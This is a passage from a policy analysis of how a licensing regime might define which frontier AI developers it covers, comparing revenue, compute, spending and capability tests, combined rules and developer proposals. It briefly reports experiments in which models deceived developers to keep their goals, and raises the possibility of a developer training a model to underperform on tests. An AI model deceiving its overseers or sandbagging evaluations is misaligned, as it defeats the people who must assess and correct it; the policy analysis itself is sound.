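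DeepSeek-R1 used about a twenty-fifth of the compute that SB 53 requires, so removing the law's revenue test would not bring DeepSeek under it. The same is probably true of MiniMax and Z.ai, which each spent far less on a year's final training runs than a single 10^26-operation run would cost under the cheapest of Denain and Wu's assumptions.

Meta, by contrast, gave away Llama 3.1-405B but earns far more than $500 million a year from advertising. Giving models away does not keep such a company below a revenue threshold. Llama 3.1-405B still did not make Meta a frontier developer, because Epoch AI estimates that it used less than half the required compute.

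The revenue test would work poorly for a developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, released it for free and had no other business. The developer would have the lightest duties, even though its model could spread more widely than a paid one and it could not recall copies that people had downloaded.

### Companies that earn their money elsewhere

Bommasani and colleagues also worried that a size test might cover huge companies in other industries that are only exploring the use of AI. A test of revenue alone would require thousands of banks, supermarkets and oil companies to get a license. SB 53 avoids this problem because it places no duties on a supermarket chain until the chain starts a training run above 10^26 operations.

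Some AI developers belong to groups with other large businesses. Under SB 53, SpaceX's launch revenue counts toward xAI's total because Elon Musk controls both companies. This seems right if the test is meant to identify who can pay. It would be a strange way to measure risk, because xAI's models would be no safer if SpaceX lost its launch contracts.

Affiliate rules depend on control, which SB 53 doesn't define. A start-up could argue that nobody controls it, and that only its own sales count, even if a trillion-dollar cloud company owned 30 percent of it and supplied all its chips. SB 53 does cover control exercised "directly or indirectly". The FRONTIER Act's wording, which was already in the June federal draft, is narrower. If courts took it literally, a laboratory owned directly by a rich parent could leave out the parent's revenue.

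### What revenue could decide under a license

If a license rule applies a revenue test after a compute test, the revenue test can only remove developers from coverage. For example, an exemption for frontier developers with revenue below $500 million would apply only to companies that had trained a model above 10^26 operations or were about to. The regulator would know only that these companies had less revenue than the ones it covered, which is a good reason to help them with their applications but not to let them train without review.

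A better rule would require a license regardless of the developer's revenue, and use revenue to adjust some of the license's obligations. Companies below a revenue threshold could, for instance, file simpler paperwork or receive a publicly funded audit. Their safeguards against theft should not be lighter, because a stolen model is just as useful to the thief whatever its developer's revenue.

Revenue has a drawback as a basis for fees. If the fee were a share of revenue, the laboratory with $3 billion in the bank would pay nothing, because it has no revenue. If the fee were 1 percent of the planned run's cost, the laboratory would pay $2 million for its $200 million run, the same as any established company planning a run of that size.

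Revenue is more useful for setting fines, which have to be large enough to matter to the company. California's maximum of $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of any large frontier developer's annual revenue. The EU has two limits, a share of worldwide turnover and a fixed amount, which are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The percentage allows fines that matter to the largest companies, and the fixed amount lets the Commission fine a developer with no sales.

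## Covering developers by what their models can do

A coverage rule could test directly for dangerous abilities instead of relying on indirect signs such as revenue, spending and training compute. It could require a license from any developer whose model can, for example, break into well-defended computer systems on its own. Under American law, laboratories similarly test children's products for lead, regardless of the manufacturer's size. Bommasani and colleagues use this example to explain thresholds based on a model's test results, which they think suit policies meant to prevent the misuse of particular abilities.

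A capability rule would cover a small firm that builds a dangerous model cheaply and leave out one that spends heavily on methods that don't work. Tests based on compute, spending or revenue would misclassify both firms.

### From a dangerous ability to a covered developer

Drafters would first choose which abilities count as dangerous. ARI's blueprint lists five risks that every covered developer's safety policy must address: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; cyberattacks; the automation of AI research; harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence campaigns; and autonomy, which includes loss of human control over a model.

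Some capabilities are much harder to test than others. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention early experiments in which advanced models tried to deceive their developers to keep their original goals, but researchers disagree about whether models would behave that way outside a laboratory. Regulators would have to resolve that disagreement before writing a legal test for deceptiveness. The ability to carry out cyberattacks is easier to test, because an attack on a test system either works or fails.

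The next step is to choose the tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, used 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI also runs longer tests on simulated company networks. One takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

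AISI reports scores without setting a pass mark, but a license requirement would need one. Suppose the rule covered any developer whose model solved at least half of the expert tasks. With only eight such tasks, a single task could decide whether a company had to stop and apply for a license, since a model that solved four would meet the threshold and one that solved three would not. A longer test would reduce the role of luck. Not publishing a pass mark would be worse, because companies could not tell in advance what would stop them. ARI complains that the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria".

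Finally, if testing shows that a model has the specified capabilities, the rule covers the organization that trained it. Since that model already exists, the license would apply to whatever the organization trains next.

### A general score measured against the best model

A rule could cover any developer whose model comes close to the best in overall ability, without listing dangerous abilities. The EU AI Act's presumption about models that match the most advanced ones rests on the same idea, though the Act sets no score for it.

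Epoch AI publishes a suitable measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. If a rule covered every developer with a model within 8 points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4, the cutoff would be 151.4. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta would be covered because of models they released in the first half of 2026. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, would just be covered, because its Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6. Alibaba's best score in Epoch's table is 150.2 and Z.ai's is 149.9, so neither would need a license.

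Epoch's range of uncertainty for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. The ranges for the Alibaba and Z.ai models are about as wide, so a regulator can't really use the index to tell the three companies apart, although the rule would treat one differently from the other two. A regulator could cover anyone whose range reached the cutoff, but that would also cover many weaker models.

Like a moving compute threshold, a relative score has the flaw that a company can drop out of coverage because a rival improved. A general score may also be a poor guide to any particular danger. A model could gain several points by getting better at mathematics without becoming more useful to someone trying to break into computer networks.

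### The developer's own declared levels, and the case of Astra

Several large developers already sort their models into levels of danger under their own policies. A coverage rule could use those levels and require a license from any company that declares one of its models has reached the highest level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two capability levels, High and Critical. The company does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For a model that reaches Critical, it must also reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans a release. Critical therefore works like a condition for continuing to build a model, which makes it closer than High to a license for development.

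OpenAI defines a model's cyberattack capability as Critical if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" or, given only a general goal, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of tests on GPT-6 Astra, a model still in development, it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach that level.

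OpenAI based that decision on several kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. On the new test, Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

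This is much better evidence of danger than an operation count. But a regulator that relied on it would have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one must be. OpenAI can settle such questions by judgment, with a group of its own leaders overseeing the framework, whereas the regulator would have to apply the words to companies that disagree with it.

Using declared levels would also make coverage depend on what each company chose to write. OpenAI could redefine Critical, for example. A company that set its top level higher than OpenAI's would need a license later for the same ability, and a company with no levels would never need one. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that these company policies might lead the industry to agree on which risks to track and how to measure them. Declared levels would be a sounder legal test after such an agreement.

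### Ability appears too late

Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a capability rule would cover a developer only after it had done some of the dangerous training. OpenAI first announced its concern about Astra's existing capabilities 25 days before it confirmed that the model had reached the dangerous level. If a license had depended on that confirmation, OpenAI could have worked on Astra until then without one. A rule that applied as soon as a developer could not rule out the dangerous level would have covered OpenAI earlier, from early August, but most of the risk from theft or misbehavior had already begun by then.

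Testing a model during training is of limited help. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. A half-trained model may have abilities that testers can't yet bring out, and sometimes there may be no definite answer about what it can do until training ends.

A developer can pause training partway through. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions until 28 August, when it had new security requirements in place. A regulator could require a similar pause when a partly trained model reached the capability threshold. But it would be inspecting a project already under way, and the first model to reach the threshold would always have got that far without a license.

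### Reasons not to look

If a bad test result meant a company needed a license, the company would be better off not running the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that a coverage rule based on dangerous properties would create "quite perverse incentives" for developers to avoid investigating their models or disclosing what they find. They consider this especially harmful because the public currently depends on the large developers for most of what it knows about the risks. OpenAI published its doubts about Astra before it was sure. If the announcement had meant losing the right to continue training, OpenAI might well have waited for a clearer result or designed a narrower test.

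A developer could also run the tests on a weaker version of its model. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests of the ordinary product would mostly measure those refusals. OpenAI's results on Astra's hacking skills come from the version for approved security professionals. A regulator would need a version without the safeguards and some assurance that the developer had not trained it to do badly on the test.

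Companies that judge for themselves whether a rule applies to them tend to conclude that it doesn't. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York policy on AI under which this led to widespread "null compliance", meaning that companies did nothing and outsiders could not show that they were required to act.

### Tests that wear out, and results that depend on effort

Models quickly outgrow tests. GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, was a serious challenge for GPT-3.5 in December 2022. Within 16 months the best models had effectively solved it, according to RedMonk (2026), an industry analyst firm, and by late 2024 an open DeepSeek model scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, roughly 96 percent. Astra has also effectively solved ExploitBench.

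When all the leading models score 100 percent on a test, a rule still works if its pass mark stands for a fixed dangerous ability, but a rule that compares each model with the best one fails because their scores are the same. Leaked answers are a problem for both rules, since a model that has memorized the solutions can pass without having the ability.

Test results also depend on how much computing the tester lets the model use. According to a summary of *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a 2026 study, GPT-5.3 Codex completed half of the hacking tasks that take a human expert about 3.1 hours. When the researchers gave the model 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. If a rule set its threshold at eight hours, the same model would fall below it with the smaller token budget and above it with the larger one.

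AISI acknowledges that its setup probably understates what open models can do, because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance. A regulator could set the testing budget at roughly what a serious attacker would spend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives some idea of that amount. It reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 for each of six releases. A test limited to $50 might have found the model harmless.

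### Capable models from developers below every threshold

Despite these faults, a capability test can find developers that the other criteria miss. Epoch AI's table lists its general scores alongside estimates of training compute for some models.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
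| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Grok 4 used about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and has practically the same score. Only Grok 4 exceeds the American threshold of 10^26. The comparison slightly favors Kimi K2.5, because Moonshot released it six months later and could draw on research published in that time. Epoch also labels its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even if that figure were five times too high, Grok 4 would still have used about 17 times as much compute.

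DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 are open-weight models, so anyone can download their parameters, run them and modify them. AISI points out that once a developer releases such a model, it can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and others can remove its safeguards. Failing to require a license therefore does the most harm when a dangerous model is open-weight.

Epoch's general index put these models an average of four months behind the leaders from January to May 2026, compared with about three months in an October 2025 estimate. AISI compared the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with those of earlier closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months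 earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, the gap was six to ten months.

| Measured by | What the tests covered | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills, combined index | 6 to 7 months |

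These figures don't show whether the gap in hacking is closing, because AISI and Epoch used different tests on different models. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, agreed with AISI that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but stressed that it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Public benchmarks may also make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public benchmarks.

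If the gap stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model would have Astra's hacking skills some time between January and April 2027. AISI cautions against that kind of projection. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen, and its results don't predict whether open models will make similar ones. But people designing a license to prevent irreversible harm can't assume that open models won't, and the developers most likely to build such models are ones that compute and spending tests would leave out.

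Some official schemes already have this gap. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk doesn't cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Distillation is one way followers might keep up. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude are good evidence that at least one developer copied from a leader on a large scale. They don't show how much of its models' ability came from copying. Measurements of the gap can't show this either, because a follower's test score would look the same whether it had distilled a rival's model, learned from published papers or found a better method itself.

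A capability rule has an advantage here, because testing the finished model avoids disputes over how to count distillation and synthetic data. Deciding what to do about the models being copied is harder. A license could require leading developers to detect and block mass copying, which would slow down unlicensed followers wherever they were based.

### Independent tests and forecasts before the run

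Independent testing partly addresses the complaint about incentives, because models get tested even if their developers would rather not test them. Under ARI's blueprint, government teams would test the models of covered developers, and a separate team of examiners would inspect the developers' safety practices. Tests can show that a model crossed a dangerous level of capability and the developer did nothing, and examiners can find out whether a developer never ran its own tests.

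ARI also proposes that no developer be penalized merely for a truthful disclosure about the automation of its research. A capability-based license can't offer the same protection, because a truthful report of a dangerous ability triggers the license requirement.

Governments can test an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation, as AISI and CAISI did with GLM-5.2. One long run on AISI's simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 for the Claude models. A regulator could easily afford to screen every notable open release this way, though assessments by human experts would cost far more. But an open model is already public by the time the regulator can test it. With a closed model, the regulator can act before release but needs the developer to grant access.

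A duty to forecast would let regulators require a license before a model is trained. Before a large training run, the developer would have to predict the range of scores the model would get on the official tests. If the top of that range reached the pass mark, the developer would need a license to start the run. For example, a developer whose model scores 148 on Epoch's index might forecast a score between 150 and 160 for its next one. If the pass mark were 158, it would have to apply for a license.

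The scaling laws give such forecasts some basis, but Caputo notes that models sometimes acquire abilities that nobody predicted. A forecast of the hacking skill a model will gain from a training run that is mostly reinforcement learning would be little better than an educated guess. Developers would also have reason to underestimate. A regulator could check each forecast against the finished model and require a wider margin from companies whose earlier forecasts were too low.

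A simpler remedy is to require a license one level below the level considered dangerous. OpenAI reached High in February 2026 and Critical in September. If High had triggered the requirement, OpenAI would have needed a license for all its later runs, starting seven months before it declared Astra dangerous enough to require safeguards during development. But a model can skip the warning level in a single generation, and the jumps AISI saw in April suggest that this is plausible.

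### Capability as a supplement

Ball and Ramakrishnan think coverage should not depend on unsettled questions such as which abilities are dangerous, since regulation exists partly to help answer them. This is a good argument against using capability as the only criterion, but it is weaker if a compute or spending test already covers the large developers and capability only adds others.

If a company already needs a license because of its compute, testing its models honestly doesn't affect whether it is covered. Smaller developers still have an incentive to hide what their models can do, but the regulator can test their open models itself. Z.ai, for example, spends too little and has too little compute to meet most of the criteria described so far, but after AISI's results for GLM-5.2, a regulator could have required it to get a license before training its next model. The EU's power to designate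 models under Annex XIII works similarly, but designation imposes duties for that model and doesn't require permission for the next training run.

ARI would go further and eventually replace the compute test. It wants the regulator, with technical help from CAISI, to adopt "a workable capabilities-based definition" of a frontier model. ARI sets no date for the change and proposes no tests or thresholds, though the five risk areas in its blueprint would presumably be the starting point.

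The change might suit ARI's plan, which mostly places continuing duties on developers that already have such models. It would work badly for a license, which would still need the compute test for unfinished training runs.

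## Combining criteria, and who would then be covered

ARI's blueprint would cover a developer only if it had both trained a large enough model and spent enough on training. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws and proposals up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that US bills often combine criteria in this way, pairing a compute threshold with one for computing cost or revenue. The nine texts largely agree on what developers should do, such as writing a safety framework, but differ over which developers to cover.

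### Requiring every criterion, or any one

An all-of rule covers only developers that meet every criterion, while an any-of rule covers developers that meet at least one. Suppose 15 companies have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, 10 companies spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and 7 companies meet both criteria. An all-of rule would cover 7 companies, and an any-of rule would cover 18.

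An all-of rule also misses more dangerous developers than an any-of rule but wrongly catches fewer harmless ones. If four tests each miss one dangerous developer in ten and wrongly catch one harmless developer in ten, and their errors are independent, an all-of rule would miss 34 percent of the dangerous developers (1 − 0.9^4) and wrongly catch one harmless developer in 10,000. An any-of rule would miss one dangerous developer in 10,000 and wrongly catch 34 percent of the harmless ones.

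Real tests don't err independently. A laboratory that trains cheaply tends to fall below the compute, spending and revenue thresholds together, so a rule that covers developers who meet any one of them would find fewer extra developers than it would if the errors were independent. A capability test errs on different companies, so adding one would help more.

An any-of rule is harder to evade than an all-of rule. A developer can escape an all-of rule by failing whichever test is easiest to fail, for example by postponing sales until its model is finished. To escape an any-of rule, it has to stay small on every measure, and a company that does this has mostly given up competing at the frontier. Each further test in an all-of rule gives developers another way out, even if drafters added it to make the law more precise.

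The drawback of an any-of rule is the number of organizations it covers. If revenue is one of the tests, the rule covers all the banks and supermarkets that a revenue test alone would. ARI expects the number of covered developers to grow even under its own narrow rule, and doubts that the government could continuously examine all of them.

Drafters can also combine the two kinds of rule, as in "compute, and either revenue or spending", or require an organization to meet a minimum number of tests from a larger set. Under EU accounting law, for example, a company counts as small if it stays within at least two of three limits, on its balance sheet, turnover and number of employees.

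### Tiers, rebuttal and designation

Tiers let lawmakers use a broad coverage rule for light duties and a narrow one for heavy duties, as the FRONTIER Act does. A license is harder to divide, because a developer either has permission to train or doesn't, but its conditions can vary. For example, every covered developer might need a license, while only the largest would have inspectors permanently on site.

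Rebuttal and designation, which are both part of the EU's rules for general-purpose models, correct a numerical threshold's errors case by case. Rebuttal exempts companies that the threshold covers by mistake, and designation adds dangerous companies that it misses.

Rebuttal is probably more reliable than designation, because the company has the relevant evidence and a strong motive to produce it. To designate a company, a regulator has to notice it and then build a case from whatever it can find out. But rebuttal might force a company that needs a license to postpone its training run while the regulator reads the evidence. A deadline for the regulator would limit that delay.

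### The EU's gatekeeper test

The EU's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, uses all of these devices except tiers. It places duties on gatekeepers, large companies whose online platforms connect many businesses with their customers. Under Article 3 of the act, a gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, run a service that is an important gateway to customers, and hold an entrenched position or be about to gain one. Because all three conditions call for judgment, the act supplies numbers that create a presumption for each:

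- Impact: EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value averaging at least €75 billion in the last one, and the same service in at least three member states.
- Gateway: at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- Entrenched position: those user numbers in each of the last three years.

A company must therefore meet every criterion, but it can meet one of them in more than one way. This mattered for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which argued that its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion and that its high market value came mainly from its business in China. The EU's General Court rejected its challenge in July 2024, holding that the market value showed the company's financial strength.

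Market value would be a useful addition to a license rule because it could cover a laboratory that has no customers, and so no revenue, but is valued by investors who have put in $3 billion. However, a private company's valuation changes only when it raises money, and a state laboratory has no valuation.

Companies that meet the numerical thresholds must notify the European Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate them. In February 2024 it accepted that Apple's iMessage and three Microsoft services, including the Bing search engine, should not be covered although they met the thresholds. In April 2024 it added Apple's iPadOS, the operating system for iPads, although it had too few consumers to meet them. The Commission had designated seven companies by May 2024.

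The iMessage investigation took about five months and the iPadOS investigation almost eight. The services stayed on sale throughout, so the delay did little harm. But a developer with thousands of idle chips could not easily wait eight months to start a training run, and a dangerous developer could finish several runs while a regulator investigated whether to designate it.

### Scoring banks instead of testing them

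The Financial Stability Board, a body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, publishes a yearly list of banks whose collapse could damage the world's financial system. It uses a scoring method from the Basel Committee, the international group of bank supervisors. The method gives equal weight to five features: size, links to other financial firms, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and activity across borders.

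For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. They average these shares and express the result in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. A bank with 130 basis points or more goes on the list, and its score places it in one of five tiers that require extra capital of 1 to 3.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The top tier is empty, to discourage the largest banks from growing into it. The list published in November 2025 has 29 banks. Supervisors can add a bank below the cutoff only in exceptional cases.

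A score is a middle ground between requiring every criterion and requiring any one of them, because a high value on one measure can make up for a low value on another. Suppose a regulator scored AI developers on compute, research spending, revenue and number of users. The laboratory with no customers might account for 3 percent of the leading developers' compute and 3 percent of their spending, with no revenue and no users. Its average share would be 1.5 percent, or 150 basis points, which is above the banks' cutoff despite the two zeros.

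The method has two drawbacks for a license. Shares are relative, so a developer could fall off the list because its rivals grew, just as it could drop below a moving compute threshold. The Basel Committee also designed the score to measure how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is. A low-cost laboratory with a dangerous model would have tiny shares of compute, spending and revenue, and so a score near zero.

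Adding capability to the average wouldn't help much. Recent leading models score between about 145 and 160 on Epoch AI's index, so every developer would have nearly the same share of the total. Capability works better as a separate reason for designation.

### Naming the companies

A rule can list the companies it covers instead of setting criteria. The accord on AI safety that President Trump signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 takes this approach. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the other signatories were leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed that their companies would set up internal safety controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest.

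The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation. The accord is worth examining as a coverage rule because a passage quoted in the Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* suggests that lawmakers might later turn the steps into law.

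Size and technical ability did not determine which companies signed the accord. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. Citing Semafor and Politico, she adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated the draft, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support. Nvidia signed although it mainly sells chips. Apple was not at the lunch, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*. No Chinese developer signed either.

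In July 2023, the Biden White House announced *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* with a similar list of companies, which began with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only four of those seven signed in 2026. A treaty that had named the seven in 2023 would have needed an amendment to cover xAI, which has since trained the largest model whose size is publicly known.

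A company named on a list knows at once that it needs a license, and it can't dispute how to count its compute. A list keeps these advantages if a regulator writes it by applying published criteria, as the European Commission and the Financial Stability Board do. But a list is of little use if companies can choose whether to be on it, because the company that most needs supervision can stay off.

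### What the developers propose

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation in the summer of 2026. In *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) found that all three want independent testing before release and rules aimed at a small class of the most powerful models. They disagree about whether the government should be able to block a release. All three have a commercial interest in where the line for coverage is drawn, since rules that burden new rivals more than established firms would help them.

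Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) suggests identifying frontier developers by a combination of computing power, computing cost, test results, revenue and research spending. It gives two example cutoffs, annual revenue of about $100 million, or research or capital spending of about $1 billion a year, and invites start-ups to comment.

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would exempt small and newly founded firms by setting a threshold for either yearly revenue or total research spending. The word "either" allows two different rules. Under an all-of rule, a developer is covered only if it exceeds both thresholds. Under an any-of rule, exceeding one is enough. A laboratory that spends $1.2 billion a year on research and sells nothing would be exempt under the first rule and covered under the second. Lawmakers might also have chosen just one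 of the two measures.

Anthropic's next plan, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic thinks a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models come to need less compute to train.

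Here the money tests largely determine which companies are covered. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs between $12 million and $56 million, a small amount for a company that spends $1 billion on research. The compute test mainly excludes large spenders that train only small, specialized models. But it doesn't require a model to be general-purpose, so a carmaker with a large enough driving model could also be covered.

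Counting only revenue from AI would exclude a supermarket's grocery sales and SpaceX's rocket launches. But the regulator would have to decide how much of the advertising income from an AI-assisted search engine counts, and a company like Google or Meta could argue over that for years. The outcome would hardly matter for those two, whose research spending would cover them anyway, but it would matter for a company that spent less than $1 billion on research.

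OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law that builds on those of California, New York and Illinois. It gives no numbers for who would be covered, but its wording implies a different coverage rule for each kind of check. "Large frontier developers" would hire an outside auditor every year. The most capable models would undergo a government evaluation before public release. Developers above unspecified capability thresholds would undergo periodic technical assessments.

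If "large" has the same meaning as in the state laws, a laboratory without sales would avoid the audits, and also the evaluations as long as it released nothing. Only the technical assessments could apply to it, depending on a threshold that nobody has written.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique published by the Institute for Security and Technology, objects to that gap. OpenAI wants to spare start-ups, but she argues that the audits and evaluations would act as a "tollbooth" just when a start-up tries to reach the frontier. She says nobody can tell whether the plan protects newcomers or established companies until someone specifies the threshold and who pays. She also counts only about five frontier laboratories, few enough for the government to assess them itself.

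Google's plan, proposed by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, is for a standards body modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that supervises American brokers. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would write benchmarks for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026).

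Those benchmarks could eventually serve as a capability criterion, but at first the body would see only what developers chose to submit. FINRA itself is stricter, because nearly every American firm that trades securities for the public has to join, whatever its size. Copying that requirement would produce a license based on activity, and someone would still have to define which activity requires a license.

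### Six developers under the same thresholds

The table below compares six types of developer against four thresholds: a training run above 10^26 FLOP, research spending above $1 billion a year, group revenue above $500 million a year, and a score of at least 150 (GPT-5's score) on Epoch AI's index. The all-of column covers developers that meet all four thresholds, and the any-of column covers those that meet at least one.

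Three rows use real companies, and "est." marks answers that rest on outside estimates. The other three are invented. The laboratory without sales has done a training run above 10^26 FLOP and spends $1.2 billion a year. The state laboratory has a similar program funded by taxes. The conglomerate earns $40 billion from other businesses and adapts a strong open-weight model for its own use.

| Developer | Run above 10^26 FLOP | Research above $1 billion | Revenue above $500 million | Score of 150 or more | All-of rule | Any-of rule |
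|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large established laboratory (OpenAI) | Unclear | Yes (est.) | Yes | Yes (est.) | Unclear | Covered |
| Laboratory without sales (invented) | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown until tested | Not covered | Covered |
| Efficient low-cost laboratory (Z.ai) | Probably not (est.) | No | No | Just below (est.) | Not covered | Just misses (est.) |
| State laboratory (invented) | Yes | Yes | No, unless taxes count | Unknown unless the state allows tests | Not covered | Covered |
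| Conglomerate that modifies others' models (invented) | No | No | Yes | Yes, from the original model | Not covered | Covered |
| Open-weight firm (Moonshot) | Probably not (est.) | Not public | Not public | Just above (est.) | Not covered | Just covered (est.) |

The all-of rule doesn't clearly cover anyone. Even OpenAI's coverage is uncertain on public evidence, because Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are both around 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP and OpenAI has not published the size of its later runs. A regulator with access to the company's records could settle that, but such access would not change the result in the other five rows. The laboratory without sales is excluded because it fails a single test, although it does the same work as an established one.

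The any-of rule covers the conglomerate, which has not trained a large model and needs a license only because it is rich and started from another organization's good model. The rule also covers Moonshot but not Z.ai, although their index scores are too close to distinguish and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did very well on AISI's hacking tests.

Requiring any two of the four tests works a little better. This rule covers the laboratory without sales, the state laboratory and OpenAI, and leaves out Z.ai. Whether it covers Moonshot depends on figures the company hasn't published. But it still covers the conglomerate, because of its revenue and its borrowed score. Drafters could fix that by counting only the capability a company adds through its own training, which would require testing the model before and after that training.

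Anthropic's 2026 criteria would comfortably cover OpenAI, since their compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the table. They would also cover the laboratory without sales because of its spending. The conglomerate would stay outside unless it earned more than $500 million from AI and the regulator counted the original model's compute as its own. Z.ai and Moonshot would probably stay outside too, Z.ai because it spends and earns too little and Moonshot because Epoch AI's estimate for its Kimi K2.5 falls short of 10^25 FLOP. The criteria therefore cover the expensive laboratories but miss cheaper ones, which only designation or a capability test would bring in.

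The state laboratory would meet the same criteria through its budget if the law counted a government body as a developer and the government disclosed what it spent.

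## What happens when a firm grows or shrinks

The comparison of six developers treats each one as unchanging. An AI company can raise billions, find customers or fail to, run out of cash and get bought, sometimes within five years. A coverage rule must therefore specify dates as well as thresholds.

### How a rule keeps time

A company's entry date is the day it becomes covered. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run. It joins the large tier on the same day if its revenue in the preceding calendar year was high enough. Otherwise, it usually joins on the 1 January after a year in which its revenue passes the threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a company's size is checked on the first day of every month.

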